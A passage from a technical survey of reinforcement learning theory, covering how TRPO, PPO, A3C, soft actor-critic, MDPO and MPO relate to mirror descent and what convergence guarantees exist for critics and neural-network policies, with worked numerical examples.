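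PPO drops the KL limit as well. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) divides each sampled action's new probability by its old one and clips that ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a good action had probability 0.5, the objective gives no further credit for raising it above 0.6. The clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped L, but not on J, so TRPO's theorem does not carry over. Clipping doesn't strictly limit the ratio either. As Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, a clipped sample contributes no gradient, but gradients from other samples still change the shared network and can push the ratio further outside the range.

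### Exact TRPO is the regret-minimising algorithm

The improvement theorem shows only that performance doesn't fall, so the policy might still stop improving before it reaches the optimum. Neu and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen for an idealised TRPO that knows the MDP, stores the policy in a table and computes exact values.

They wrote the KL limit as a penalty with weight 1/η. The old policy's visits multiply both the advantages and the penalty in each state, so each state can solve its own problem whatever its weight. The solution is

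πnew(a|s) ∝ πold(a|s) × exp(ηAold(s,a)),

which is Hedge in every state. Neu and colleagues call the algorithm "completely equivalent" to that of Even-Dar and colleagues. Its regret bound then implies that the policies approach the optimum, a much stronger result than never getting worse.

There is a catch in the direction of the KL divergence. The closed form above comes from penalising KL(πnew‖πold), while TRPO limits KL(πold‖πnew). For the improvement theorem this makes no difference. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, points out that the same bound holds in both directions. For the equivalence it does matter. Penalising KL(πold‖πnew) gives

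πnew(a) = πold(a) / (η(λ − Q(a))),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and η = 1, one update from 0.50 gives 0.71, against Hedge's 0.73. With η = 10 it gives 0.95, against 0.99995. Neu and colleagues write that the version Schulman and colleagues implemented differs only in its learning rate, which overlooks the direction. The two updates agree closely when steps are small, so the equivalence remains a good guide to how TRPO behaves with exact values. *Mirror Learning* (2022) words the result more carefully, as one about a variant of TRPO.

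### The entropy bonus in A3C

The same analysis led to a warning about another popular algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Volodymyr Mnih and others published in 2016. A3C trains one network from many copies of the agent running in parallel. It adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective in each visited state but computes advantages from plain reward, so an action gets no credit for leading to states where the policy will have high entropy.

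If A3C fully optimised its objective in each round, the new policy would be proportional to exp(A/τ), where A is the advantage in plain reward. Neu and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for this scheme and believed that it does not converge, for two reasons. The objective is not concave, so training can stop at a poor solution. It also changes whenever the policy does, and unlike TRPO's objectives, which add up to a regret, A3C's have no clear meaning as a sum, so gradient steps may never settle.

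A one-state example shows the first danger. Each round the agent either continues, which earns 1, or stops, which earns nothing and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, always continuing is worth 100. Suppose τ = 5 and the initial policy continues with probability 0.5. The A3C-style update raises this probability to 0.60, then 0.62, and it settles at about 0.63, where the policy is worth 1.7. Continuing is worth only slightly more than stopping under this policy, because the agent would soon stop anyway, and the entropy bonus offsets that small advantage. Soft policy iteration, which includes future entropy in its values, raises the probability to 0.85, 0.98 and 0.99996 in three updates, and its final policy is worth almost 100.

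Neu and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, taking the gradient of the complete regularised objective, including the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. This problem is concave in the visit frequencies, and solving it by dual averaging provably converges. They warn about what can happen under A3C's objective, but in their own grid experiment the two objectives performed very similarly.

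### Soft actor-critic, step by step

Soft actor-critic includes future entropy in its values, as soft policy iteration does. Haarnoja and colleagues derived it by replacing both steps of that procedure with gradient steps on neural networks. The version most people use comes from a second paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which removed a redundant network and let the algorithm tune τ. This version keeps an actor π, two critics Q₁ and Q₂, and a slowly changing copy of each critic, and repeats the following steps.

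1. Choose an action from the current policy and store the state, action, reward and next state in a buffer, which holds up to a million such records in the original paper.
2. Draw a random batch from the buffer, 256 records in the original paper. For each record, sample an action a′ from the current policy in the next state s′ and compute the critic target

   y = r + γ × [min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − τ log π(a′|s′)],

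   where Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are the slow copies. Take one gradient step on each critic to reduce (Q(s,a) − y)².
3. Take one gradient step on the actor to reduce the average of

   τ log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)),

   with a drawn from the policy itself. This equals τ times the KL divergence from the policy to the Gibbs target, apart from a term the policy doesn't affect.
4. Take one gradient step on the temperature to reduce the average of −τ(log π(a|s) + H̄), where H̄ is a target entropy. If the policy's entropy is below the target, τ rises, and if it is above, τ falls.
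5. Move each slow copy 0.5% of the way towards its critic.

Suppose the reward is 1, the slow critics estimate 10 and 12 for the next action, log π is −1, τ is 0.2 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × (10 + 0.2), or about 11.1. The target uses the smaller estimate because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates, and so tends to choose those that a critic has overestimated.

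Updating the actor requires the gradient of its loss with respect to its parameters, but the loss depends on randomly sampled actions. Soft actor-critic computes each action as a differentiable function of the state and random noise, so the gradient can pass from the critic through the action to the actor's parameters.

The first version of soft actor-critic had a fixed temperature τ, which its designers set by multiplying the rewards by 5 on four of their tasks and by 20 on one simulated humanoid. These factors correspond to temperatures of 0.2 and 0.05. The second version maximises reward subject to a minimum average entropy, so τ becomes the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. Adjusting the multiplier by partial gradient steps provably works under convexity assumptions. Haarnoja and colleagues say that these assumptions do not apply to neural networks, but report that they "found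 this approach to still work in practice".

### Where the soft policy iteration theorem stops applying

The theorem says that soft policy iteration finds the best policy in an allowed set Π. Soft actor-critic violates each of the following assumptions.

| Soft policy iteration, as proved | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|
| One policy in Π is best for every state's improvement problem | One network trades states off against one another |
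| Exact Q-values for the current policy | One gradient step towards a target that uses older estimates |
| A full solution of the improvement step | One gradient step on the average loss over a batch |
| Finitely many actions | A squashed Gaussian over continuous actions |
| A fixed temperature | A temperature that changes during training |

Once a network represents the policy, the new policy is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the old one in every state. Suppose a robot's network cannot distinguish a charged battery from a low one, so it gives the same probability of charging in both cases. The robot has always worked on a low battery, so its buffer contains only low-battery states. Charging has an advantage of 3 in those states, so at a low temperature always charging minimises the actor loss. The robot then earns nothing, and its value falls from 5 to about 0. The theorem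 excludes this case, because the best policy for a low battery is the worst one for a charged battery. A larger network would help only if the buffer also included charged-battery states.

The second assumption matters because the proof compares policies using the old policy's true Q-values. If every estimate is within δ of the truth and the improvement step is exact, the new policy's soft value can fall by up to 2δ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could lower it by as much as 20. Chen and colleagues proved convergence with one critic update per policy update, so stopping evaluation early isn't necessarily a problem. But their proof covers the tabular case, with a critic that is a single estimate of the current policy's values. Soft actor-critic uses the minimum of two critics, which need not be the Q-function of any policy.

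The improvement argument only needs the new policy to be at least as close to the Gibbs target as the old one. In a table with exact values, a single gradient step on the actor achieves this in every state if the step is small enough. However, a single step breaks the last part of the proof, which concludes that the limit is optimal because no policy in Π can improve on it in one step. That conclusion requires each update to find the policy in Π closest to the target. With a network and a random batch, the improvement argument fails too, since a step that lowers the average loss can raise it in some states. Zorba and Valko analyse the single step directly, and also restrict the original guarantee to finite action sets and complete solutions.

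Soft actor-critic samples a number from a Gaussian and applies the hyperbolic tangent to bring it between −1 and 1. The proof requires bounded entropy, but the entropy is no longer bounded when actions are continuous. Using a Gaussian also restricts Π. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, with steering of −0.5 or 0.5, but hits it at 0. The Gibbs target has two sharp peaks, which the squashed Gaussian can't reproduce, so the actor usually settles on one side. Even if every other assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only the best policy in Π, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

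When the temperature changes, successive policies are measured against different objectives, so their soft values need not rise. The robot's best soft value from a charged battery is about 14.9 at τ = 1 and 14.3 at τ = 0.1, although the best policy at τ = 0.1 earns more reward. A fall in soft value during training may therefore not mean that the policy got worse.

### Mirror descent on a neural network

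Tomar and colleagues started instead from the mirror descent update and tried to keep as much of it as possible. In their on-policy algorithm, mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), the network maximises the average over visited states of

Σ π(a|s) Aₖ(s,a) − (1/η) × KL(π‖πₖ).

It takes 10 gradient steps on the same data before collecting more, and η falls from 1 towards 0 over the run. More than one step is needed because each round starts with π equal to πₖ, where the KL penalty has zero gradient. The first step is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step, and the penalty takes effect only from the second.

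The off-policy version samples states from a buffer and takes one gradient step per interaction. It uses an old copy of the policy as πₖ and updates that copy every 1,000 steps. Its actor loss is the average of log π − log πₖ − ηQ. Replacing πₖ with the uniform policy turns this into soft actor-critic's loss. Tomar and colleagues therefore describe soft actor-critic as a trust-region method around the uniform policy, although this reference policy stays fixed, unlike TRPO's.

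It would be natural to make soft actor-critic more cautious by adding (1/η) × KL(π‖πₖ) to its actor loss. Neumann, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Utility of Mirror Descent in Off-policy Actor-Critic*, showed that the result isn't a mirror descent step. Mirror descent replaces the loss with a linear approximation at the current policy before adding the penalty. Expected Q-value is already linear in the action probabilities, so for that loss the two recipes agree. Soft actor-critic's loss also contains τ log π, which linearisation freezes at τ log πₖ. The two losses, averaged over actions from the new policy, are

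- mirror descent: −Q + (τ − 1/η) log πₖ + (1/η) log π
- added penalty: −Q + (τ + 1/η) log π − (1/η) log πₖ

When η = 1/τ, the old policy drops out of the mirror descent loss, leaving the soft actor-critic loss. A loss that instead adds a penalty for moving away from the old policy still slows the update. For example, with two actions worth 1 and 0, τ = 0.5 and η = 2, one exact mirror descent step raises the probability of the better action from 0.50 to its final value of 0.88, while a step on the penalised loss raises it only to 0.73.

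For a tabular policy, the difference between the two losses only changes the step size. Minimising the penalised loss exactly gives the mirror descent update with step size η/(1 + ητ), so the earlier convergence results still apply. A network trained for only a few gradient steps minimises neither loss exactly. Its first step is the same under both losses, but later steps differ.

### Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

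*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), known as MPO, separates the search for a better policy from the training of the network. The first step finds the distribution q over actions that maximises expected Q-value, subject to a limit on KL(q‖πold). The solution is q ∝ πold × exp(ηQ), which is the Hedge update with the step size η set by the KL limit. The second step trains the network to imitate q by raising the probability of sampled actions in proportion to their weights, exp(ηQ), subject to a limit on KL(πold‖πnew).

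The second limit is necessary because the first doesn't restrict the network. *V-MPO* (2019), an on-policy successor, also limits q and the trained policy separately. According to the original MPO paper, the second limit greatly improved stability, kept the network from overfitting the sampled actions and made its entropy less likely to collapse. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) derives the second limit from a prior belief that the new policy should be close to the old one. The limit is therefore the designer's assumption, and no improvement theorem requires it. For Gaussian policies, *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) splits it into separate limits on the mean and the spread, so the designer can let one change faster than the other.

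Imitating q minimises KL(q‖π), whereas soft actor-critic minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In the obstacle example, if q puts half its weight at −0.5 and half at 0.5, the best-fitting plain Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so its most likely action hits the obstacle. The KL limit slows the move to that policy but doesn't change the fit. Neumann and colleagues note that MPO's constraint plays a similar role to mirror descent but doesn't produce a mirror descent update.

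| Algorithm | Reference for the new policy | How the reference enters |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Previous policy | Limit on average KL(old‖new) |
| PPO | Previous policy | Clipped probability ratios, no KL term |
| MDPO | Previous policy | Penalty on KL(new‖old) |
| Soft actor-critic | Uniform policy | Entropy bonus |
| MPO | Previous policy | Limit on KL(q‖old), then on KL(old‖new) |

### What authors claim for their algorithms

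Some algorithms, such as Efroni and colleagues' optimistic algorithm with its counts and bonuses, have guarantees that cover them exactly as an agent would run them. The papers that introduced the deep algorithms in this section contain no proof of such a guarantee.

Other proofs cover only an idealised version of the algorithm. In their abstract, Schulman and colleagues claim "guaranteed monotonic improvement" for the exact procedure and say that TRPO itself "tends to give monotonic improvement". They are less careful in their closing discussion, where they credit the scalable method with "strong theoretical foundations". Haarnoja and colleagues likewise say in their introduction that the convergence proof applies to policy iteration with an entropy bonus, and they describe soft actor-critic as based on an approximation to it. But in their discussion of related work they write that "we prove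 that our method converges to the optimal policy" within a given class, whatever the parameterisation. The theorem supports that sentence only if "our method" means soft policy iteration.

Neu and colleagues claim a "theoretical justification" for algorithms that others had derived heuristically. They say their work does not justify entropy regularisation statistically, meaning it does not show that the technique helps an agent learn from limited data in an unknown environment.

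A guarantee can also serve only as motivation for a design. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* quotes TRPO's bound, which takes a maximum over all prompts, and then replaces the maximum with an average over the batch "for tractability". The bound explains why the method limits KL divergence, but its guarantee doesn't cover the limit the method uses. Tomar and colleagues similarly describe their step-size schedule as motivated by mirror descent theory, while acknowledging that the theory requires a convex objective and the reinforcement learning objective isn't convex.

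## Proofs with learned values and restricted policies

The tabular proofs assume accurate Q-values and a policy that can change in one state without changing in others, and neural networks provide neither. Researchers have extended the regret argument to inaccurate critics and to policies with shared parameters, and recently to an actor that takes one gradient step per update, as in soft actor-critic. Each extension adds terms to the bound that further training doesn't remove, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on their size.

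### The cost of a wrong critic

In *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a stored dataset and can't collect more data. They measure how much worse the agent performs than a comparator, which can be any policy whose states and actions appear often enough in the dataset.

Suppose the learner in each state runs Hedge on the critic's estimates fₖ instead of the true Q-values. The critic's target for a state and action is the reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next state under πₖ. A perfect critic equals its target everywhere. The average shortfall is then 1/(1−γ) times the sum of three averages over the rounds:

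- Hedge's regret on fₖ, in the states that the comparator visits;
- the amount by which fₖ falls below its target, at the comparator's states and actions;
- the amount by which fₖ exceeds its target, at the states and actions of πₖ.

Optimistic algorithms split their regret in the same way, but they can correct overestimates by visiting the states and actions whose values are too high. An offline agent can't collect new data, so it uses a pessimistic critic, roughly the lowest estimate that still fits the data. Pessimism keeps overestimation along the agent's own path close to zero or below. The remaining error is underestimation along the comparator's path, and its size depends on how well the data cover that path.

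The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the comparator visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. Squared errors are never negative, so the critic's mean squared error over the pairs the comparator visits is at most C times its mean squared error on the data.

Suppose 97% of the records in the delivery robot's log are of working on a low battery, 2% of working on a charged one and 1% of charging a low one. Starting from a low battery, the best policy spends about 43% of its discounted time charging a low battery and 57% working on a charged one, so C is about 43. If the critic's typical error on the log is 0.1, its typical error on the best policy's path could be 0.1 × √43, or about 0.65. After division by 1 − γ = 0.2, the bound allows a loss in value of up to about 3.3. If the log contained no record of charging, C would be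 infinite and the bound would be useless.

Hedge's own part of the bound is at most

V_max × √(KL(comparator‖π₁)/(2K))

after K rounds, where V_max is the largest value the critic can output and the KL divergence is an average over the comparator's states. Earlier bounds had log|A| in place of the KL divergence, which ruled out continuous actions. If the comparator and the starting policy are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance B apart, the KL divergence is only B²/(2σ²). It is infinite for a comparator that always takes one exact action. For that case Li and colleagues prove a separate bound, which applies if the set of actions is convex and bounded and the critic changes smoothly with the action. The number of action dimensions times log K then takes the place of the KL divergence.

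### Averaging out noise

The bound above allows for the worst possible errors. Errors that vary randomly from round to round do less harm, because mirror descent averages them, as Vieillard and colleagues showed in *Leverage the Average*. Zorba and Valko write out the policy that n exact updates with an entropy bonus produce from a uniform start. In terms of rewards, with Q̂ₖ as the critic's estimate in round k, it is

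πₙ(a) ∝ exp(η × [Q̂ₙ₋₁(a) + (1−ητ) Q̂ₙ₋₂(a) + (1−ητ)² Q̂ₙ₋₃(a) + …]).

The entropy bonus gives older estimates less weight, whereas without it all past estimates have equal weight. At η = 1/τ, the setting that gives soft actor-critic's target, only the latest estimate counts.

Suppose one action is better than another by 0.2, and each estimate of this difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often the policy prefers the worse action after many updates.

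| ητ | Standard deviation of the averaged error | Chance of preferring the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.2% |

A small ητ also makes the policy slow to react. When ητ is 0.01, an estimate keeps more than a third of its original weight after 100 rounds, even though it describes the value of a policy the agent no longer uses.

Averaging only cancels errors that change sign. If the critic's features can't tell two situations apart, it may overestimate the same action in every round, and the average will contain the full error. The formula also requires the policy to equal the expression above exactly. A tabular policy can do this by adding each new estimate to a running total. A neural network would have to represent the sum of many earlier networks, so in practice it is trained to approximate the sum, which adds further errors in every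 round.

### Policies with shared parameters

Suppose an update moves the policy parameters θ in the direction v, to θ + ηv. The log-probability of an action then changes by roughly ηv·∇log π(a|s), where ∇log π(a|s), called the score, measures how strongly each parameter affects that log-probability. Hedge would change the log-probability by η times the advantage, plus a constant that depends only on the state. The update therefore imitates Hedge if v·∇log π(a|s) equals the advantage for every state and action. The compatible function approximation error is the average difference between the two over the comparator's states and actions.

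Li and colleagues prove that the average regret after K updates is at most

B × √(2β × KL(comparator‖π₁)/K) + (average compatible function approximation error),

where B is the largest allowed length of v, and β limits how quickly the scores change as the parameters move. The proof follows the Hedge proof. Each update reduces the KL divergence from the comparator to the policy by at least η times (the comparator's average advantage minus the approximation error), less a correction of order η². Agarwal and colleagues had used a similar decomposition for the natural gradient, in the case where the agent collects its own data.

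The error is zero for a softmax table, because its scores can represent any advantage. It is also zero if the policy is proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)) for fixed features φ and the critic is a weighted sum of the same features. Otherwise it can be nonzero, and it doesn't shrink with more updates or data. An entropy bonus doesn't remove it either. Srikant (2021) notes that the geometric convergence rate for fixed features holds only up to this error.

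### When states compete for the same parameters

With a tabular policy, each state has its own low-regret learner, so the proof holds whichever states the comparator visits. When states share parameters, an update that helps in one state can hurt in another, and the right compromise depends on how often the comparator visits each state, which is unknown to the agent. Li and colleagues call this contextual coupling.

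Coverage lets squared errors carry over from the data to the comparator's path because they are never negative, but this does not work for regret, which can be negative. For example, a regret of 1 in one state and −1 in another averages to zero on data that include both equally, while a comparator that visits only the first state has an advantage of 1.

Their example has two states, A and B, and two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives a reward of 0. The policy has one parameter, which sets the probability p of taking action 1 in state A. In state B the policy takes action 1 with probability 1 − p. The dataset includes every state and action equally often, and the critic is exact.

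Every episode lasts one step, starting in A in one version of the problem and in B in the other. The comparator takes action 1 with probability 0.75 in the starting state, so its expected reward is 0.75. The agent falls short by 0.75 − p in the first version and by 0.75 − (1 − p) in the second. The two shortfalls add up to 0.5 whatever p is. Since the dataset, the critic and the policy class are the same in both versions, an algorithm that uses only these produces the same sequence of policies in both. Its average shortfall is therefore at least 0.25 in at least one version, however long it trains.

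Li and colleagues also give a longer problem with a known starting state and a dataset that a real policy could have produced. This addresses two possible objections, that an agent usually knows where its episodes start and that no policy could have collected data from both states if every episode starts in the same one. From the start, the agent moves to one of two states and stays there. The dataset contains both equally often, but under the learned policy the agent ends up in one of them five times out of eight. A deterministic update that treats the two directions of θ symmetrically never moves θ from zero, because the data favour neither direction. The policy's value stays at 1.5, while the comparator's is 1.69.

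The result covers updates that average over the stored data without reweighting it. Soft actor-critic also averages its actor loss over stored states, although its buffer keeps receiving new data from the current policy. An agent that weighted states by its own current visits would escape the two-state trap, since it would soon give B no weight. Doing this offline requires importance weights, which correct for the difference between the data and the current policy. According to Li and colleagues, weights for whole trajectories have high variance, while estimating weights for individual states often requires data that covers every policy the agent might try.

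*Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (Uri Sherman, Tomer Koren and Yishay Mansour, 2025) analyses mirror descent weighted by how often the agent itself visits each state. It replaces compatibility with the assumption that, if a policy is worse than the best one in its class, moving towards some other policy in the class gives a first-order improvement proportional to the gap. Both versions of the two-state problem satisfy this assumption, although their actor and critic are incompatible.

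### Two repairs for offline learning

Li and colleagues keep the unweighted data and instead choose the update direction so that the compatible function approximation error is small.

The least-squares update uses linear regression to choose the v for which v·∇log π best fits the critic's advantages on the data. Because the fit uses squared errors, the regret bound again depends on coverage, through the term √(Cε), where ε is the mean squared error of the best possible fit. If the actor and critic are compatible, ε is zero, and the number of updates needed for an average regret of ε′ grows as 1/ε′².

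The two-state example shows what happens otherwise. At p = 0.5, matching the advantages requires v = 1 in state A and v = −1 in state B. Least squares gives v = 0, so the policy never changes. The best fit has ε = 0.25, and with C = 3 the bound on regret is 0.87, which is consistent with the actual regret of 0.25. The repair therefore still permits this failure, but makes it depend on ε, which a designer can reduce, for instance by having the actor and the critic share features.

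The other repair is a distributionally robust update. It minimises the largest average error over all reweightings of the data that the coverage coefficient allows, which amounts to solving a linear programme. Positive and negative errors can now cancel, so the error term is never larger than √(Cε) and is sometimes much smaller. However, the designer needs a reasonably tight estimate of C.

If the data come from the comparator, for example a human expert, no reweighting is necessary. The update then only has to match the average advantage over the expert's actions, and Li and colleagues show that it usually moves the policy towards the expert's choices, as imitation learning does. In a small test problem with expert data, the robust update approached the expert's performance, while least squares levelled off at a worse policy. The robust update is limited to matching the expert, which was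 not optimal in that test.

### Actors and critics that learn together

The results above assume a separate critic routine that returns a good estimate in every round. Other proofs include the critic's learning in the analysis.

A compatible critic is a weighted sum of the actor's scores. If least squares fits it to the true advantages on data from the current policy, the part of the advantages that it can't represent is uncorrelated with every score, so it has no effect on the policy gradient. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a critic of this type in an algorithm that updates the actor and the critic in a single loop. Its bounds omit the critic's approximation error, which earlier bounds included as a permanent term.

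*On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for finite state spaces, actor-critic converges to a nearly optimal policy when the actor and critic learn on the same schedule. Getting within ε of the optimum takes about 1/ε³ samples, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

Labbi and colleagues showed that, with an entropy bonus and an exact critic, the noise in the sampled gradient fades near the optimum. The fast tabular rate still holds with an inexact critic if its error is small enough. Before the policy nears the optimum, the noise can still be large. Its variance is at most the squared length of the true gradient divided by (1−γ) × π_min × ρ_min, where π_min is the smallest probability the policy gives any action and ρ_min is the probability of the least likely starting state. With γ = 0.9, ten equally likely starting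 states and π_min = 0.01, this bound is 10,000 times the squared length of the gradient.

### Very wide neural networks

One way to obtain guarantees for neural networks is to make them so wide that they behave like linear models. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units that sums the units' outputs and divides by √m. If about half the units are active for a given input, each of their weight vectors has to move by only about 2/√m to change the network's output by 1. With 10,000 units that is 0.02, while the starting weights are of order 1. Nearly all the units that were active at the start therefore stay active, so the network is almost a weighted sum of fixed random features. Fitting it to a target is then nearly a linear regression, which gradient descent solves.

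In *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (2019), Boyi Liu, Qi Cai and colleagues proved that variants of PPO and TRPO with wide enough networks approach the optimal policy. The networks approximate mirror descent closely enough for the regret argument to work, with an extra error that shrinks as the width grows. *Finite-Time Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Neural Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2024) analyses the natural gradient with an entropy bonus, along with gradient clipping and weight decay, which practitioners already use. In that proof, entropy regularisation and weight decay keep the algorithm stable.

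Networks used in practice are far from this regime. A typical network for simulated robots has 256 units per layer. If it has to output a Q-value of 100, the calculation above gives a movement of 12.5 per weight vector, much larger than the starting weights. Keeping the movement at 0.02 would take 100 million units. The regime also excludes feature learning. A robot that steers from camera images has to learn which patterns of pixels matter, and a network can't do that if its features stay at their random initialisation. Width doesn't remove the need for coverage either, since a wide network can still be wrong about states that its data rarely include.

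### Soft actor-critic with one gradient step

The proofs for wide networks cover algorithms that train the actor until it nearly matches its target. Soft actor-critic takes only one gradient step for each target. Zorba and Valko analyse this single step for the kind of policy that soft actor-critic uses, under several simplifications.

The policy is a squashed Gaussian, as in soft actor-critic. The Gaussian's mean is a linear function of fixed state features, its spread is fixed, and the policy parameters stay within a ball of fixed radius. The critic is an oracle, so the proof doesn't cover how it learns. Its estimates must be smooth in the action and within ε_crit of the true Q-values for every state and action. The analysis is at the population level, so every gradient is an exact average with no sampling noise. The algorithm repeats four steps.

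1. Obtain the critic's estimate Q̂ₙ for the current actor.
2. Mix the states that the current actor visits into the replay buffer, in which older data gradually fade.
3. Compute the next target by one exact mirror descent update, πₙ₊₁ ∝ πₙ^(1−ητ) × exp(ηQ̂ₙ), where πₙ is the previous target and not the current actor.
4. Take one gradient step of size h on the actor, to reduce its average KL divergence to the target over the buffer. If the parameters have left the ball, move them back to its edge.

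The target always stays an exact mirror descent sequence, so the regret argument applies to it directly. The rest of the proof bounds how far the actor lags behind. After N updates, the regularised value of the best actor so far falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

1/(ηN) + η + (tracking error) + (approximation error).

The first two terms are the usual ones for mirror descent. The tracking error measures how much closer the actor could have come to the target with its available parameters. The approximation error consists of ε_crit and the distance that would remain even with the best parameters.

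### The curvature condition

Gradient steps can track a moving target reliably if the loss has a single valley. The actor's loss generally doesn't, because a Q-function with several peaks gives the Gaussian several places to settle. Zorba and Valko prove that the loss has a single valley if the critic isn't too curved compared with the temperature. For one action dimension, the condition is that

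|d/da [(1 − a²) × dQ̂/da]| stays below 2τ

for every action a between −1 and 1, in every state and at every update. With several dimensions, a matrix of similar derivatives takes the place of the single one.

This is a strong requirement. Integrating it over the range of actions shows that the estimated values of the best and worst actions in a state must differ by less than 4τ log 2, or about 2.8τ. The Gibbs target, exp(Q̂/τ), is then less than 16 times as dense at the best action as at the worst. At a temperature of 0.2, all the actions in a state must have estimated values within about 0.55 of one another. For Q̂ = −ka², which peaks in the middle, the condition requires k to be below τ/2, so at the same temperature the value can fall by at most 0.1 between the middle and the edge. The steering problem, in which a robot can pass an obstacle on either side but must not hit it, would violate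 the condition unless the penalty for hitting the obstacle were small compared with τ.

The condition is sufficient, but soft actor-critic may well work without it. Zorba and Valko tested its effect in small MDPs with τ = 1, where they could solve for the exact Q-values. They added errors of the same maximum size to two copies of the critic. In one copy the errors varied slowly with the action and satisfied the condition, and in the other they oscillated quickly and violated it. This comparison separates the effect of curvature from that of accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the condition holds for a critic learned by a network.

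### Tracking a moving target

Under the curvature condition, the tracking error with the mirror descent target is at most a constant times

(1/(hN) + η/h²)^(1/4).

A small η slows the target down, so an actor that takes one step per round can keep up. But mirror descent then makes less progress per round, which gives rise to the 1/(ηN) term in the main bound. Setting η proportional to N^(−4/5) makes both terms shrink like N^(−1/5). This factor is 0.1 for N = 100,000 and 0.063 for a million. With τ = 1 and 100,000 updates, η is at most 0.00005, so the target barely moves in any one round.

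With soft actor-critic's usual Gibbs target, the corresponding bound is

(1/(hN) + (1/τ + χη)/h²)^(1/4),

where χη is the share of new data that enters the buffer in each round. The 1/τ term doesn't shrink with more updates or a smaller η. Suppose the critic's estimates lie between −10 and 10 and τ is 0.2. If the estimate for an action goes from one extreme to the other, the exponent of the Gibbs target changes by 100 in one round. With the mirror descent target and η = 0.001, the exponent changes by at most 0.02.

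This comparison is between two upper bounds, so the actor may still track the Gibbs target even though the Gibbs bound doesn't vanish. The Gibbs proof allows the critic to change completely between rounds, but one small actor step usually changes the true Q-values only a little, so a sharper argument might reduce the term that doesn't vanish. The current theorem gives a reason to prefer the mirror descent target and no convergence guarantee for the Gibbs target.

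The mirror descent target is harder to implement than its formula suggests because each target builds on the previous one, which makes its exponent the weighted sum of all past critics from the section on averaging. The theorem doesn't cover off-policy MDPO, which instead uses an old copy of the actor as its reference and therefore carries any error the actor has made into the next target.

### What remains in the bound

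The approximation error depends on how well a Gaussian with a fixed spread can match the target. The initial target is uniform over the actions. In their simulations, Zorba and Valko used a standard deviation of 0.15, which makes the actor's KL divergence from this target about 1.2 for each action dimension. A standard deviation of about 0.9 would match it closely but would be too wide for a sharply peaked target. The bound includes the square root of the actor's KL divergence from the target, averaged over all the updates. Contextual coupling doesn't contradict the theorem, because if different states move the shared parameters in different directions, no setting of the parameters is close to the target everywhere, and the approximation error is large.

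The coverage assumption is mild by comparison. It concerns only the optimal policy, and it limits the root mean square of the ratio between that policy's visits and the starting distribution. Many earlier proofs limit the largest ratio instead. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where 0.1% of episodes start, the largest ratio is 100, while the root mean square is about 3.3.

Zorba and Valko list the effect of sampling and the critic's learning as open problems. The constant in their theorem is finite but has no stated value, so practitioners can't use the theorem to work out how many updates are enough.

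### An earlier claim to cover soft actor-critic

Two years earlier, Xiong, Fazel and Xiao (2024), in *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization*, had claimed that their convergence guarantees cover soft actor-critic with general function approximation. Their method, DAPO, trains a network to approximate each mirror descent target and measures the remaining error with a divergence that matches the mirror map. When the mirror map is negative entropy, this is the KL divergence from the network's policy to the target, which weights each action by its probability. An earlier method, AMPO, used the squared difference between the network's scores and the target's, which counts an error on an action the policy almost never takes as much as an error on its most likely action.

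The mirror descent target at η = 1/τ is soft actor-critic's Gibbs target, so Xiong and colleagues conclude that soft actor-critic is a special case and that the guarantee therefore applies to it. For a constant step size, the average shortfall in regularised value over K rounds is at most a fixed error plus a term that shrinks like 1/K.

The identity between the two losses is correct, but the theorem requires η ≤ 1/(τϑ), where ϑ ≥ 1 bounds how much state visit frequencies can differ, as a ratio, among successive policies and the optimal policy. Soft actor-critic's step size of 1/τ meets this condition only if ϑ = 1, meaning that all these policies have the same state visit frequencies. That happens if actions don't affect which states come next, as in a problem with a single state. In an ordinary MDP, the theorem covers mirror descent with a smaller step size than soft actor-critic's.

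The theorem also assumes that every actor update ends close to its target, whereas the actor in soft actor-critic takes one gradient step. Zorba and Valko derive the actor's distance from its target instead of assuming it is small, but they need the curvature condition and a much simpler policy.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Zorba and Valko | Soft actor-critic in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Finitely many | Continuous | Continuous |
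| Policy | Softmax over a general network | Squashed Gaussian, linear mean, fixed spread | Squashed Gaussian, neural mean and spread |
| Actor update | Assumed nearly solved | One exact gradient step | One gradient step on a random batch |
| Critic error | Small on average over visited states | Small in every state | Unknown |
| Step size | η ≤ 1/(τϑ) | η proportional to N^(−4/5) | η = 1/τ |
| Bound on regularised value | Average policy, 1/K plus a floor | Best policy, N^(−1/5) plus a floor | None |

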